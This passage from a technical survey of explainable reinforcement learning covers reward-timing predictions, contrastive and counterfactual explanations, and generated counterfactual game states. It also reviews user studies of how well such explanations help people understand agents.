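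Towers and colleagues retrained deep Q-networks for three Atari games, using the original agents as teachers. In one training run with 25 steps, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than their teachers: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. Training was about 10 per cent slower. The lists therefore did little harm to performance, but they describe the retrained agent, which may not always act as its teacher would.

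In one Space Invaders state, the predicted rewards peaked every eight or nine steps, which fits the limit on how often the player can shoot. Training caps each reward at 1, so an expected reward can be read as the probability of a hit at that step. The first two peaks, 6 and 15 steps ahead, were sharp, and the later ones spread over several steps. But these predictions don't show how rewards at different steps are related. Predictions of 0.5 at two neighboring steps could mean one certain hit with uncertain timing, or an even chance of two hits or none.

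Readers can also use the lists to compare actions over time. In one Seaquest state, the predicted reward peaked early for firing and later for waiting, and the predictions were the same after that. Waiting would therefore delay the reward without losing it, which an RDX with a single bar for points could not show.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict the timing of named events as well as rewards, and do so for a finished policy without retraining it. They learn a value $Q_h$ that counts only the first $h$ steps, and calculate the expected outcome at step $h$ from the difference between neighboring values:

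$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a) - Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

If the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h$ is the probability of the event at that step.

They tested this on a version of the taxi task with limited fuel, where each move has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic and using fuel without moving. Starting with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish by step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and reach the passenger at about step 18 or later. Comparing the two predictions shows that the policy changes between 9 and 10 units of fuel, which would be hard to find from a few Q-values.

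This task is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities. The predictions' mean squared errors were all below 0.001, but the largest errors averaged up to 0.28 across ten runs for the actions the policy chose and up to 0.78 for the actions it didn't. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are trustworthy. The low mean errors support that conclusion, but a contrastive explanation also needs accurate predictions for the foil, where the largest errors occurred.

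### Turning a question into a policy

These comparisons change only the next action, but people often ask about a whole course of action. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

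The method turns that alternative into a foil policy by adding a second value function to the learned one:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the agent's learned values, and $Q_I$ adds value to the actions in the user's question. The foil policy applies the agent's usual rule for choosing actions to $Q_f$. In the corridor's middle square, the learned value of "down" is 0.17 higher than that of "up", so $Q_I$ must add more than 0.17 to "up" to change the choice.

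The question changes the values instead of fixing the actions, so the foil policy can still depart from the request if doing so yields more reward in the long run. The extra reward that trains $Q_I$ shrinks with the distance $d$ from the current state, in proportion to $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$. At a distance of $3\sigma$ it is almost zero, and the agent returns to its learned policy.

But the published formula for the extra reward needs correcting. It multiplies this distance weight by the foil action's *immediate* reward minus the learned action's. In the middle square both rewards are zero, so the formula adds nothing and the foil policy still goes down. If the foil action has the lower immediate reward, the formula penalises it. For the foil policy to choose the foil action, the extra value must exceed the gap in Q-values, $Q_t(s,a_t) - Q_t(s,a_f)$, where $a_t$ is the learned action and $a_f$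 the foil.

The system then simulates both policies with a known or learned model of the environment. Classifiers translate the states into terms such as "next to a trap", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under the learned policy but not under the foil. TalkToAgent also simulates alternative policies, but a language model writes them as code. Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people about which explanations they preferred, but didn't test whether the simulated consequences were accurate.

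A list of consequences does not show how often each one occurs. If one policy's route passes one trap and the other's passes ten, "next to a trap" appears in both lists and drops out of the comparison.

Ruggeri and colleagues also object that the method follows only the most likely trajectory. In their taxi task, the most likely sequence of ten moves has no traffic, but its probability is only $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. An explanation based on that trajectory would leave out the risk of running out of fuel, which might be the reason for refuelling first. The objection applies to the simplest version of the method, since van der Waa and colleagues mention calculating the probabilities of all the trajectories as an alternative.

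### How strongly a reward influences each route

A simulated route shows where the agent would go but not what it would gain or lose by going there. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares two routes by the sources of reward near them. In its example, a robot detours down and around a wall, although the user expected a shorter route up past some stairs.

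During training, a separate model for each source of reward learns from the agent's experience. Alabdulkarim and colleagues call these models influence predictors and train them towards the target

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

where $c$ is the source, such as the stairs or the goal. The absolute value makes a large penalty count as a strong influence. To answer a question, the system runs the agent's route and the user's route in a simulator and finds the highest value of $U_c$ at each state. It averages these values along each route and turns the differences into a sentence, for example that going up brings a danger of falling down the stairs. For more complex tasks, another version looks only at the action in question and the next five steps.

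An influence differs from a component value because each predictor, as in HRA, uses the next action that maximizes its own estimate. Penalties are made positive, so the stairs predictor values states as if the robot were trying to fall. Suppose a fall gives a reward of −10 and the robot never slips. When the robot walks past the stairs, the component value for falls is 0, but the influence is 10 beside the stairs and, with a discount of 0.9, 9 one step further away. The influence measures how large and how close the penalty is, not how much it lowered the Q-value of the route.

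If the robot sometimes slips, the stairs may well be the reason for the detour. But the predictor would also give a high value if the robot avoided that route for another reason, such as a locked door, so the sentence's faithfulness needs a separate check.

### Near-optimal alternatives

Some users have no foil in mind and want to know what other good options there are. Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, search for them with a method called Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives. It divides the map into square cells and joins neighboring cells into corridors that lead away from the current state. For each corridor, the agent solves a smaller problem:

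- Inside the corridor, it receives the usual rewards.
- If it leaves through the sides, the episode ends with no further reward.
- If it reaches the end, it receives the optimal state value of the place where it arrives.

The resulting policy becomes an option if its value is at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the best possible value. The agent switches to the original optimal policy outside the corridor or beyond its end.

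Rewards in this method can't be negative, so the full policy's value is at least as high as its score in the smaller problem. The smaller problem counts no reward after the agent leaves the corridor, but the real agent can still recover and reach the goal.

Brindise and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the chance of reaching the end of the corridor. If the corridor itself contains no rewards, the bound is

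$$P \ge \frac{V_L(s)}{\gamma^{\tau}\, \max V^*}$$

where $V_L$ is the value in the smaller problem, $\tau$ is a minimum for the number of steps to the end, and the maximum is over the states at the end. A corridor can't have a high value if the agent rarely reaches the only reward in it.

One test of the method used a frozen lake with holes, where the agent slips sideways on 10 per cent of its moves. Only one option kept at least 99 per cent of the best value, and lowering the threshold to 90 per cent added a second. The agent reached the end of the first corridor in 48.6 per cent of 500 runs and the end of the second in 72.6 per cent, above the guaranteed minimums of 34.1 and 26.2 per cent. The second option isn't necessarily safer, because its corridor stops short of the goal and the agent still has to cross the rest of the lake.

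These alternatives show how much freedom the agent had. If every other corridor is much worse, the agent had little choice. If several are almost as good, the agent chose its route because of a small difference in Q-values, and a user who dislikes that route can choose another with little loss in value. The search takes much more computation as corridors grow longer, because each new cell can have several neighbors. To limit this, the algorithm stops extending a corridor once its value falls below the threshold.

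### Fresh chance events or the same ones

Suppose the taxi set off without refuelling, got stuck in traffic three times and ran out of fuel. Would it have reached its destination in the same unusually bad traffic if it had refuelled first? A new simulation draws new traffic, so it only shows how refuelling works out on a typical trip.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) studies questions of this second kind in medicine, such as whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. Answering such a question takes three steps.

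1. Write the next state as a function of the state, the action and a random quantity that stands for chance.
2. Work out which values of the random quantity could have produced what actually happened.
3. Change the action and recalculate the next state with those values.

Even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The taxi's 10 per cent chance of traffic could describe city-wide jams, which would also have delayed it on another road, or local ones, which it would have avoided. Both models predict new trips equally well, but they imply different outcomes for this trip if the taxi had taken the other road.

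Oberst and Sontag show this in an example with four possible next states, where the original action led to state 2. The table gives the probability of each state as a percentage, first for each of the two actions in general and then for the alternative action under the same chance events as the original action.

| Next state | Original action | Alternative, fresh chance | Same chance, order 1-2-3-4 | Same chance, order 1-2-4-3 | Same chance, Gumbel-max |
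|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 23 |

The two "order" columns use the same simple model of chance, which draws a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the states in proportion to their probabilities. Since the original action led to state 2, the number must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that part of the range is assigned to state 3 in one order and state 4 in the other. No amount of data can show which order is right, because both give the same probabilities for each action.

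State 3 is also an implausible answer. The alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged, so there is no reason for the outcome to change from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from the observed state to another state only if the new action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. Here the factor is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the outcome can change only to state 4.

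Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible next state a score and picks the highest:

$$s' = \arg\max_{i}\,\big\{\log P(i \mid s,a) + U_i\big\}$$

Each $U_i$ is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, so the probability of picking state $i$ is exactly $P(i \mid s,a)$. To find what would have happened under another action, one keeps values of $U_i$ that fit what happened and replaces the probabilities with those for the new action. In the example, the outcome would have remained state 2 with a probability of $1/1.3$, or 77 per cent.

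With only two outcomes, the condition reduces to an older assumption called monotonicity. For a drug that raises the overall survival rate, this means the drug never kills a patient who would have lived without it. If 60 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 40 per cent survive without it, then under this assumption a third of the treated survivors would have died without the drug. Without the assumption, the share could be anywhere from a third to all of them.

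The stability assumption is plausible but can't be tested. Under every model that fits the transition probabilities, the counterfactual returns averaged over all recorded episodes equal the new policy's expected return, so a correct average doesn't confirm the returns for individual episodes. Oberst and Sontag therefore use the individual returns to choose episodes for experts to review. In a demonstration on simulated sepsis patients, they look for cases where a learned policy would have led to a very different outcome from the treatment given.

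Given a recorded sequence of $T$ actions, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the Gumbel-max model to search for the sequence with the best expected outcome that differs from it in at most $k$ actions. A physician could then see which few decisions might have improved a patient's prognosis.

The algorithm works backwards from the end. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best expected total reward from state $s$ with $r$ steps left and at most $c$ changes still allowed, and let $a_{T-r}$ be the action in the record. Then

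$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{ R(s,a_{T-r}) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a_{T-r})\,h(s',r-1,c),$$
$$\max_{a \neq a_{T-r}} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1) \Big] \Big\}$$

The upper line keeps the recorded action, and the lower line uses up one change. $P_\tau$ is the probability of the next state given what happened at the same step in the record, so it differs from step to step. When no changes remain, only the upper line applies.

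The method produces a policy rather than a fixed list of actions because the record only partly determines the chance events. In the four-state example, the best next action might depend on whether the patient had stayed in state 2 or moved to state 4. The method requires a small number of discrete states and actions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues applied it to synthetic data and to records of cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, it explains an outcome rather than behaviour. It can identify the session where a different decision would have helped, but it can't explain why the therapist made the original decision.

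## Generating states in which the agent would act differently

A counterfactual state is a version of the current state, changed as little as possible, in which the same policy chooses a different action. For example, if an agent in Ms. Pac-Man turns right once someone erases a ghost from the screen, the ghost had kept it from turning right. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead change the recorded decisions and keep the patient's starting state fixed.

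### A robot with two actions

Suppose a delivery robot can either keep delivering or go and recharge. Its state consists of $x$, the hours of battery charge left, and $y$, the number of parcels waiting. Its Q-values are

$$Q(s,\text{deliver}) = 3x + y, \qquad Q(s,\text{recharge}) = x + 2y$$

so delivering leads by a margin of $2x - y$. In the state (3, 1) the Q-values are 10 and 5, the margin is 5, and the robot delivers. The shortest way to remove the margin is to move at right angles to the line $2x - y = 0$. If $w$ is the list of coefficients, here $(2,-1)$, and $m$ is the margin, the change is

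$$\Delta s = -\frac{m\,w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = -\frac{5\,(2,-1)}{5} = (-2,\,1)$$

This leads to (1, 2), where both Q-values are 5. With slightly less charge than that, the robot would recharge.

If $y$ cannot change, because the robot has no control over how many parcels arrive, the battery has to account for the whole margin by falling from 3 hours to 0.5. That is a change of 2.5 instead of $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$. If the robot also never lets its battery drop below one hour, no counterfactual state exists. The same issue arises with classifiers, since a rejected loan applicant may be able to earn more but can't become older. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes several methods that let users mark the features that must stay fixed.

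The answer also depends on how one measures distance. With the battery measured in half-hours, the nearest tie is at 1.75 hours and 3.5 parcels. If distance is the sum of the changes in $x$ and $y$ rather than the straight-line length, the smallest change is to the battery alone, since 2.5 is less than $2 + 1$. All these states describe the policy correctly, but they suggest different reasons for its choice.

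### Redrawing a game screen

When an agent plays from the screen, its state consists of thousands of pixels, and a deep network computes its margin. Small changes to many pixels can flip the agent's action without visibly changing the screen, so they explain nothing to a person. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore train additional networks to redraw the whole screen.

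Their method divides the agent's policy network into two parts. The first part, $A$, turns the screen $s$ into a list of 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$. The last layer, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. The agent then plays for 25 million steps, with a fifth of its actions random, and four components learn from the recorded screens:

- The encoder $E$ compresses the screen into 16 numbers.
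- The generator $G$ redraws the screen from those 16 numbers and the action probabilities.
- The discriminator $D$ tries to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone.
- The Wasserstein auto-encoder has two halves. $E_w$ compresses $z$ into 128 numbers, and $D_w$ restores it.

Each component adds a term to the training loss, averaged over the recorded screens:

$$L_{AE} = \big\lVert G\big(E(s), \pi(A(s))\big) - s \big\rVert^2, \qquad L_D = \big\lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s)) \big\rVert^2$$

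$$L_{Adv} = -\lambda\, H\big(D(E(s))\big), \qquad L_{WAE} = \big\lVert D_w(E_w(A(s))) - A(s) \big\rVert^2 + \text{MMD}$$

The first term, $L_{AE}$, trains the encoder and generator to reproduce the screen. When Olson and colleagues used only this term, the generator ignored the action probabilities because the encoder's output was enough to reproduce the screen. Changing the probabilities therefore did not change the generated screen.

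The discriminator solves this problem. It learns to predict the action probabilities by reducing $L_D$, while $L_{Adv}$ trains the encoder to maximize the entropy $H$ of those predictions, which is highest when every action looks equally likely. The encoder therefore has to discard any information that reveals the action, and the generator has to recover it from the action probabilities. If $\lambda$ is too large, the screens become unrealistic, and if it is too small, changing the action barely alters them.

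The auto-encoder is necessary because one can't simply set the probability of the desired action to 1. The agent may never produce such probabilities, and the generator draws poor screens from inputs unlike those it trained on. The MMD term, short for maximum mean discrepancy, shapes the 128-number codes into a compact distribution with fewer gaps, so that codes between those of real states still make sense. To find a counterfactual, the method starts from the code of the current state and uses gradient descent to look for

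$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \Big\{ \big\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \big\rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big) \Big\}$$

where $a'$ is the desired action. The first part keeps the code close to the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. The method then decodes $z_w^*$ into action probabilities and gives these to the generator, together with the original $E(s)$, to draw the new screen.

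In one Space Invaders example, an agent that was moving left and shooting would move right if a certain enemy were missing. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the method. That version produced a Q\*bert screen where the square up and to the right had already changed colour, so the agent would jump up and to the left instead. It also produced a Seaquest screen with two submarines, which can't occur in the game.

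One way to avoid impossible screens is to search the recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent took the desired action. Olson and colleagues tried this with 25 million frames and found that the nearest real frame was sometimes not very close to the original. Their generated screens stay close to the original but may break the rules of the game.

A more serious weakness is that the search never runs the agent on the finished screen. It finds a code that makes $a'$ more probable, and the generator produces a screen to match, but the training doesn't guarantee that the agent would choose $a'$ given that screen.

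### Translating screens from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as image translation, in which a network learns, for example, to turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Here, the screens on which the agent goes left form one group, those on which it goes right form another, and a generator network learns to translate between the groups. The method needs only examples of screens and the agent's actions, so it works without access to the agent's network.

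The design comes from StarGAN, an image translation method for more than two groups. Its discriminator has two outputs. One estimates whether a screen is real, and the generator learns to produce screens that it accepts as real. The other, $D_{cls}$, learns from real screens to predict the agent's action, and the generator tries to make it predict the desired action $a'$. The generator must also recover the original screen when it translates the new one back to the original action $a$:

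$$L_{cls} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\big], \qquad L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1\big]$$

The reconstruction term discourages unnecessary changes, since the generator would have to undo them on the way back.

Huber and colleagues also clean the training data by removing duplicate screens and random actions and balancing the number of examples for each action. Otherwise the generator would train too heavily on the few routes the agent takes most often. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, skipping these steps reduced the share of counterfactuals that worked from 59 to 45 per cent.

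The comparison of the two methods used three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different reward functions and two Space Invaders agents, one of which couldn't see its own ship. Validity is the share of generated screens on which the agent chooses the desired action. Sparsity here is the share of pixel values that stay the same.

| Agent | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Validity: Olson and colleagues | Sparsity: GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity: Olson and colleagues |
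|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, standard reward | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

GANterfactual-RL did better than the older method on every measure. It was also faster because it needs no search, taking about 0.01 seconds per screen, while the older method took between 0.02 and 6 seconds. The older method's validity scores were very low, and for four of the five agents they were hardly better than chance. If the desired actions were evenly spread, screens unrelated to them would succeed about 20 per cent of the time for the Ms. Pac-Man agents, which have five actions, and about 17 per cent for the Space Invaders agents, which have six.

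Huber and colleagues, including Olson, point out that the older method uses the agent's actions to train the codes but doesn't check the final pixels. GANterfactual-RL checks them only against $D_{cls}$, which imitates the agent, and this may be why it still fails so often. The test may also have lowered both methods' scores. The agents take four consecutive frames as input so that they can detect motion, but the researchers gave them four copies of one generated frame, which show no motion.

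A screen that fails the validity test is a false explanation, because the agent would not act as captioned in that situation. The test takes little compute, so an engineer could run it on every screen and discard the ones that fail.

### Near in pixels, far in moves

Huber and colleagues also measure proximity, which is 1 minus the average change in pixel value as a fraction of the maximum. Both methods scored above 0.99 for every agent. The measure barely separates the two methods because most of a game screen is background. Erasing an object that covers 1 per cent of the screen lowers proximity by at most 0.01, even if that object is the only ghost near the player.

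Pixel differences are also a poor measure of how far apart two situations are in a task that takes many steps. Two cars on opposite sides of a motorway barrier may be a few metres apart, but one would have to drive several kilometres to reach the other's position. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that both image methods use a definition from classifiers, where a prediction is a single event, and can therefore return states that look similar but are many steps apart.

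They also argue that an agent's action may depend on more than what it currently observes. A counterfactual could change the agent's goal or the importance of one of its objectives, which could lead to a different plan rather than a different action. Component values make it easy to calculate how changing an objective's weight would affect a greedy agent's choice. In the racing game, swerving is 2 points worse than driving straight on for progress and 5 points better for crashes. If crashes had a weight $w$, swerving's advantage would be $5w - 2$, so a greedy agent with these component values would drive straight on for any weight below 0.4. The calculation doesn't predict how an agent retrained with that weight would drive.

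Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, replace nearness in features with three measures. Their program looks for a sequence of actions $\mathbf{A} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that leads from the current state to one where the agent chooses the desired action:

- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions.
- Stochastic uncertainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the desired action at the end, given that chance events may intervene.

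Lower values are better for all three. Their example for fidelity is an agent that needs a red or a blue key to open a door. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is misleading if the agent always prefers the blue one.

The program builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for each action. At each of 300 iterations, it follows branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, then adds a branch for each action available at the end. It estimates the uncertainty by running the sequence of actions ten times in the simulator. It then discards every state where the agent doesn't choose the desired action and returns the remaining state with the lowest weighted sum of the three measures.

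The fidelity measure uses the agent's Q-values, which it converts into probabilities with a softmax:

$$F = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{Q(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s_i,b)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the state in which the agent takes $a_i$. A greedy agent does not act with these probabilities, which also depend on the scale of the reward. Q-values of 8 and 5 give probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent. Dividing every reward by ten changes these to 57 and 43 per cent but leaves the greedy policy the same. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the method as independent of the type of agent, but it needs a simulator and either Q-values or action probabilities.

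They tested it on two small grids. In one, the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, but trees and walls can block the shot and grow back after the agent chops them down. The other is a frozen lake where moves sometimes fail. The table shows results for fully trained agents.

| Measure | Dragon: RACCER | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
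| Counterfactual found | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% | 100% |
| Validity | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Possible in the game | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Reachability | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Fidelity | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Much of RACCER's advantage follows from its design, since it returns only valid states, reaches them by legal moves, and searches for low values of the last three measures. GANterfactual-RL received the worst possible score of 1 whenever its state didn't appear in a search tree from the starting state. Its scores near 1 therefore show that its states were almost never reachable within the search limit, but not how far away they were. Gajcin and Dusparic also suggest that GANterfactual-RL was at a disadvantage on these grids because it was designed for images.

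RACCER found no counterfactual in 123 of 500 cases in the dragon game and 77 of 400 on the lake. In most of these cases, a well-trained agent would never choose the desired action. For example, the agent has no reason to go left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. That leaves 43 real failures in the dragon game, or 8.6 per cent, and 5 on the lake, or 1.25 per cent (the paper prints 0.0125). With agents trained for a tenth as long, RACCER found a counterfactual in 77.6 per cent of cases in the dragon game but 43.5 per cent on the lake. GANterfactual-RL also got worse, with its validity on the lake falling from 0.46 to 0.2.

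Whether a counterfactual state should be reachable depends on the question. RACCER's states show how the situation could develop so that the agent later acts differently, which is useful to someone who wants to bring about that action. Someone who wants to know what the agent is responding to now may learn more from an impossible change. For example, a ghost can't vanish in the middle of a corridor, but erasing it directly tests whether it affected the agent's choice.

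### Bicycles between five stations

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares these methods on a more practical task, a simulation based on New York's bicycle-sharing scheme. The agent observes 38 features, such as the number of bicycles at each of five stations, and chooses where to take bicycles from, where to send them and how many to move. The paper adapts GANterfactual-RL to lists of numbers and adds two versions of RACCER that use an evolutionary algorithm instead of a tree. RACCER-Advance looks for changes in the agent's future actions, and RACCER-Rewind looks for changes in its past actions.

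They used 100 states in which the choice of action mattered most. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of them.

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 s | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | none | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

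A state counted as implausible if, for example, a station held more bicycles than it had room for. The RACCER versions can't produce such states because they only visit states that the simulator produces. Gajcin and colleagues write that RACCER also did slightly better on proximity, but in their table it has the lowest score of the four, 0.557, and GANterfactual-RL has the highest, 0.567. The difference is too small to matter much.

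The 99 per cent success rate is less impressive than it looks, because any different action counted as a success. Moving six bicycles instead of seven between the same two stations would count, but a manager who asks why the agent didn't help another station would learn nothing from it. RACCER's waiting time of more than three minutes is also a practical problem, because the bicycles may already be on their way by then.

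### Searching every nearby state

If a state consists of a few variables with discrete values, a program can find the nearest counterfactual without training a generator. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this with a breadth-first search. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each other variable that differs:

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbf{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

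The search gives the policy every state at distance 1, then every state at distance 2, and so on. The first states where the action changes are the minimal counterfactuals. For the delivery robot, if hours and parcels are whole numbers, the nearest state in which it would definitely recharge has an empty battery and one parcel, at a distance of 3.

The program can also collect all the states reachable from the original in steps of size 1 without changing the agent's action, a set that Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region. Both results describe the policy exactly, because the program queries the policy itself rather than an imitation of it. Like the image methods, the program can return states that the agent could never reach by acting.

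Elashkin and Grumberg used robustness regions to follow an agent's training in the taxi task. When a fully trained taxi was at its passenger's location, it chose to pick the passenger up. The robustness region had only three states, which differed in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. An untrained agent drove into a wall in the same situation, and its region consisted of nine largely unrelated states.

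When the taxi still had to drive to the passenger, the fully trained agent went south, and its region had 125 states. A half-trained agent went north, away from the passenger, and its region contained only the original state. A large region is not a sign of a good decision in general, because some actions, such as a pickup, are correct in very few situations, while driving in a given direction can be correct in many.

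In one state of a small navigation task, the agent moved forward, but that state belonged to a region of only two states. Moving the agent up by one cell made it turn right instead. The agent's score didn't show how fragile the decision to move forward was.

The search takes longer as the region grows. A faster version stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals, but even that is impractical for raw pixels. Changing one pixel at a time would also mean little to a person. Someone has to choose the variables, and that choice affects which states count as near.

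### Aiming at the value instead of the action

All these methods look for a change in the agent's action. Olson and colleagues remark in a footnote that they used only the policy network and would like to apply similar ideas to the value network. Their agent computes its policy and its state value from the same 256 numbers, so a similar search could look for a code with a high or low state value. But the resulting state would help explain the value estimate rather than the choice of action. For the delivery robot, the smallest change that raises the Q-value of recharging from 5 to 10 is to add one hour of charge and two parcels.

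| State | Q-value of delivering | Q-value of recharging | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 1) | 10 | 5 | Deliver |
| Target is the action: (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Target is the value of recharging: (4, 3) | 15 | 10 | Deliver |

Recharging is worth twice as much at (4, 3) as before, but delivering is still worth 5 more. The robot is close to switching to recharging at (1, 2), even though recharging is worth the same there as before. An action may have a high value in a state only because every action does.

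Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate states with extreme values to find flaws in agents. They first train a generator to redraw frames, using 10,000 frames of play. Its loss gives more weight to the pixels that most affect the agent's output, because an ordinary generator tends to leave out small objects like the ball in Pong. The loss also penalises any difference between the agent's outputs for the real and redrawn frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with either real or redrawn frames, but −8 with frames from an ordinary generator. In Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 with real frames to 31 with redrawn ones, so the redrawn frames had lost something the agent needed.

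Gradient descent on the generator's code then finds a screen that meets a chosen target. With $q_1, \dots, q_m$ as the Q-values of the $m$ actions, Rupprecht and colleagues use a smooth version of the maximum:

$$T(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

One target is a soft maximum of the Q-values, which gets closer to the highest Q-value as $\beta$ increases. Minimising it gives states where even the best action has a low Q-value. Other targets raise the lowest Q-value, widen the gap between the highest and the lowest, or raise the Q-value of one chosen action. Unlike counterfactual states, the generated states don't have to resemble any particular starting state.

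In Seaquest, the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens that raised the agent's value estimate for one action at a time. For every action, many of these screens showed very little oxygen, although going up was the only sensible action in that situation. They concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing, and when they watched it play, it died most often by running out of oxygen.

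The generated screens alone didn't prove this. A high Q-value for "left" when oxygen is low doesn't mean that the agent goes left, since the Q-value for "up" could be higher still. The screens did show that value estimates could be high even when oxygen was low, which gave the researchers a reason to look at how the agent died.

They also trained an actor-critic agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. Among 16 generated states with a low expected return, many contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how serious hitting a pedestrian would be. They then tested the agent in a simulator where pedestrians looked at their phones while crossing, and it ran the pedestrians over.

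## What people learn from these explanations

Experiments with more than 800 people have tested whether reward bars, contrasts and counterfactual states help anyone understand an agent. The same explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another, so it matters what the researchers measured:

- Preference is which explanation people choose when they see several.
- Satisfaction is how people rate an explanation, for example for usefulness or detail.
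- Goal identification is whether people can tell what an agent values most.
- Action prediction is whether people can tell what an agent will do in a given state.
- Flaw detection is whether people can pick out a defective agent and say what is wrong with it.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on measures of preference and satisfaction, which record people's opinions of an explanation rather than what they can do with it. Objective measures also have problems. Action prediction is easy to score, but an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal, and an explanation that names the next action reveals the answer. Goal identification, the measure used in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), requires several agents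 trained on different rewards. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group without explanations, since people can often work out a lot by watching the agent.

### Identifying what an agent values

Reward bars have helped people identify agents' goals. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained four driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. They also trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents that favored normal pills, power pills or edible ghosts. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 127 for the driving study and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of reward components, participants decided which one the agent valued more, or whether it valued them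 equally.

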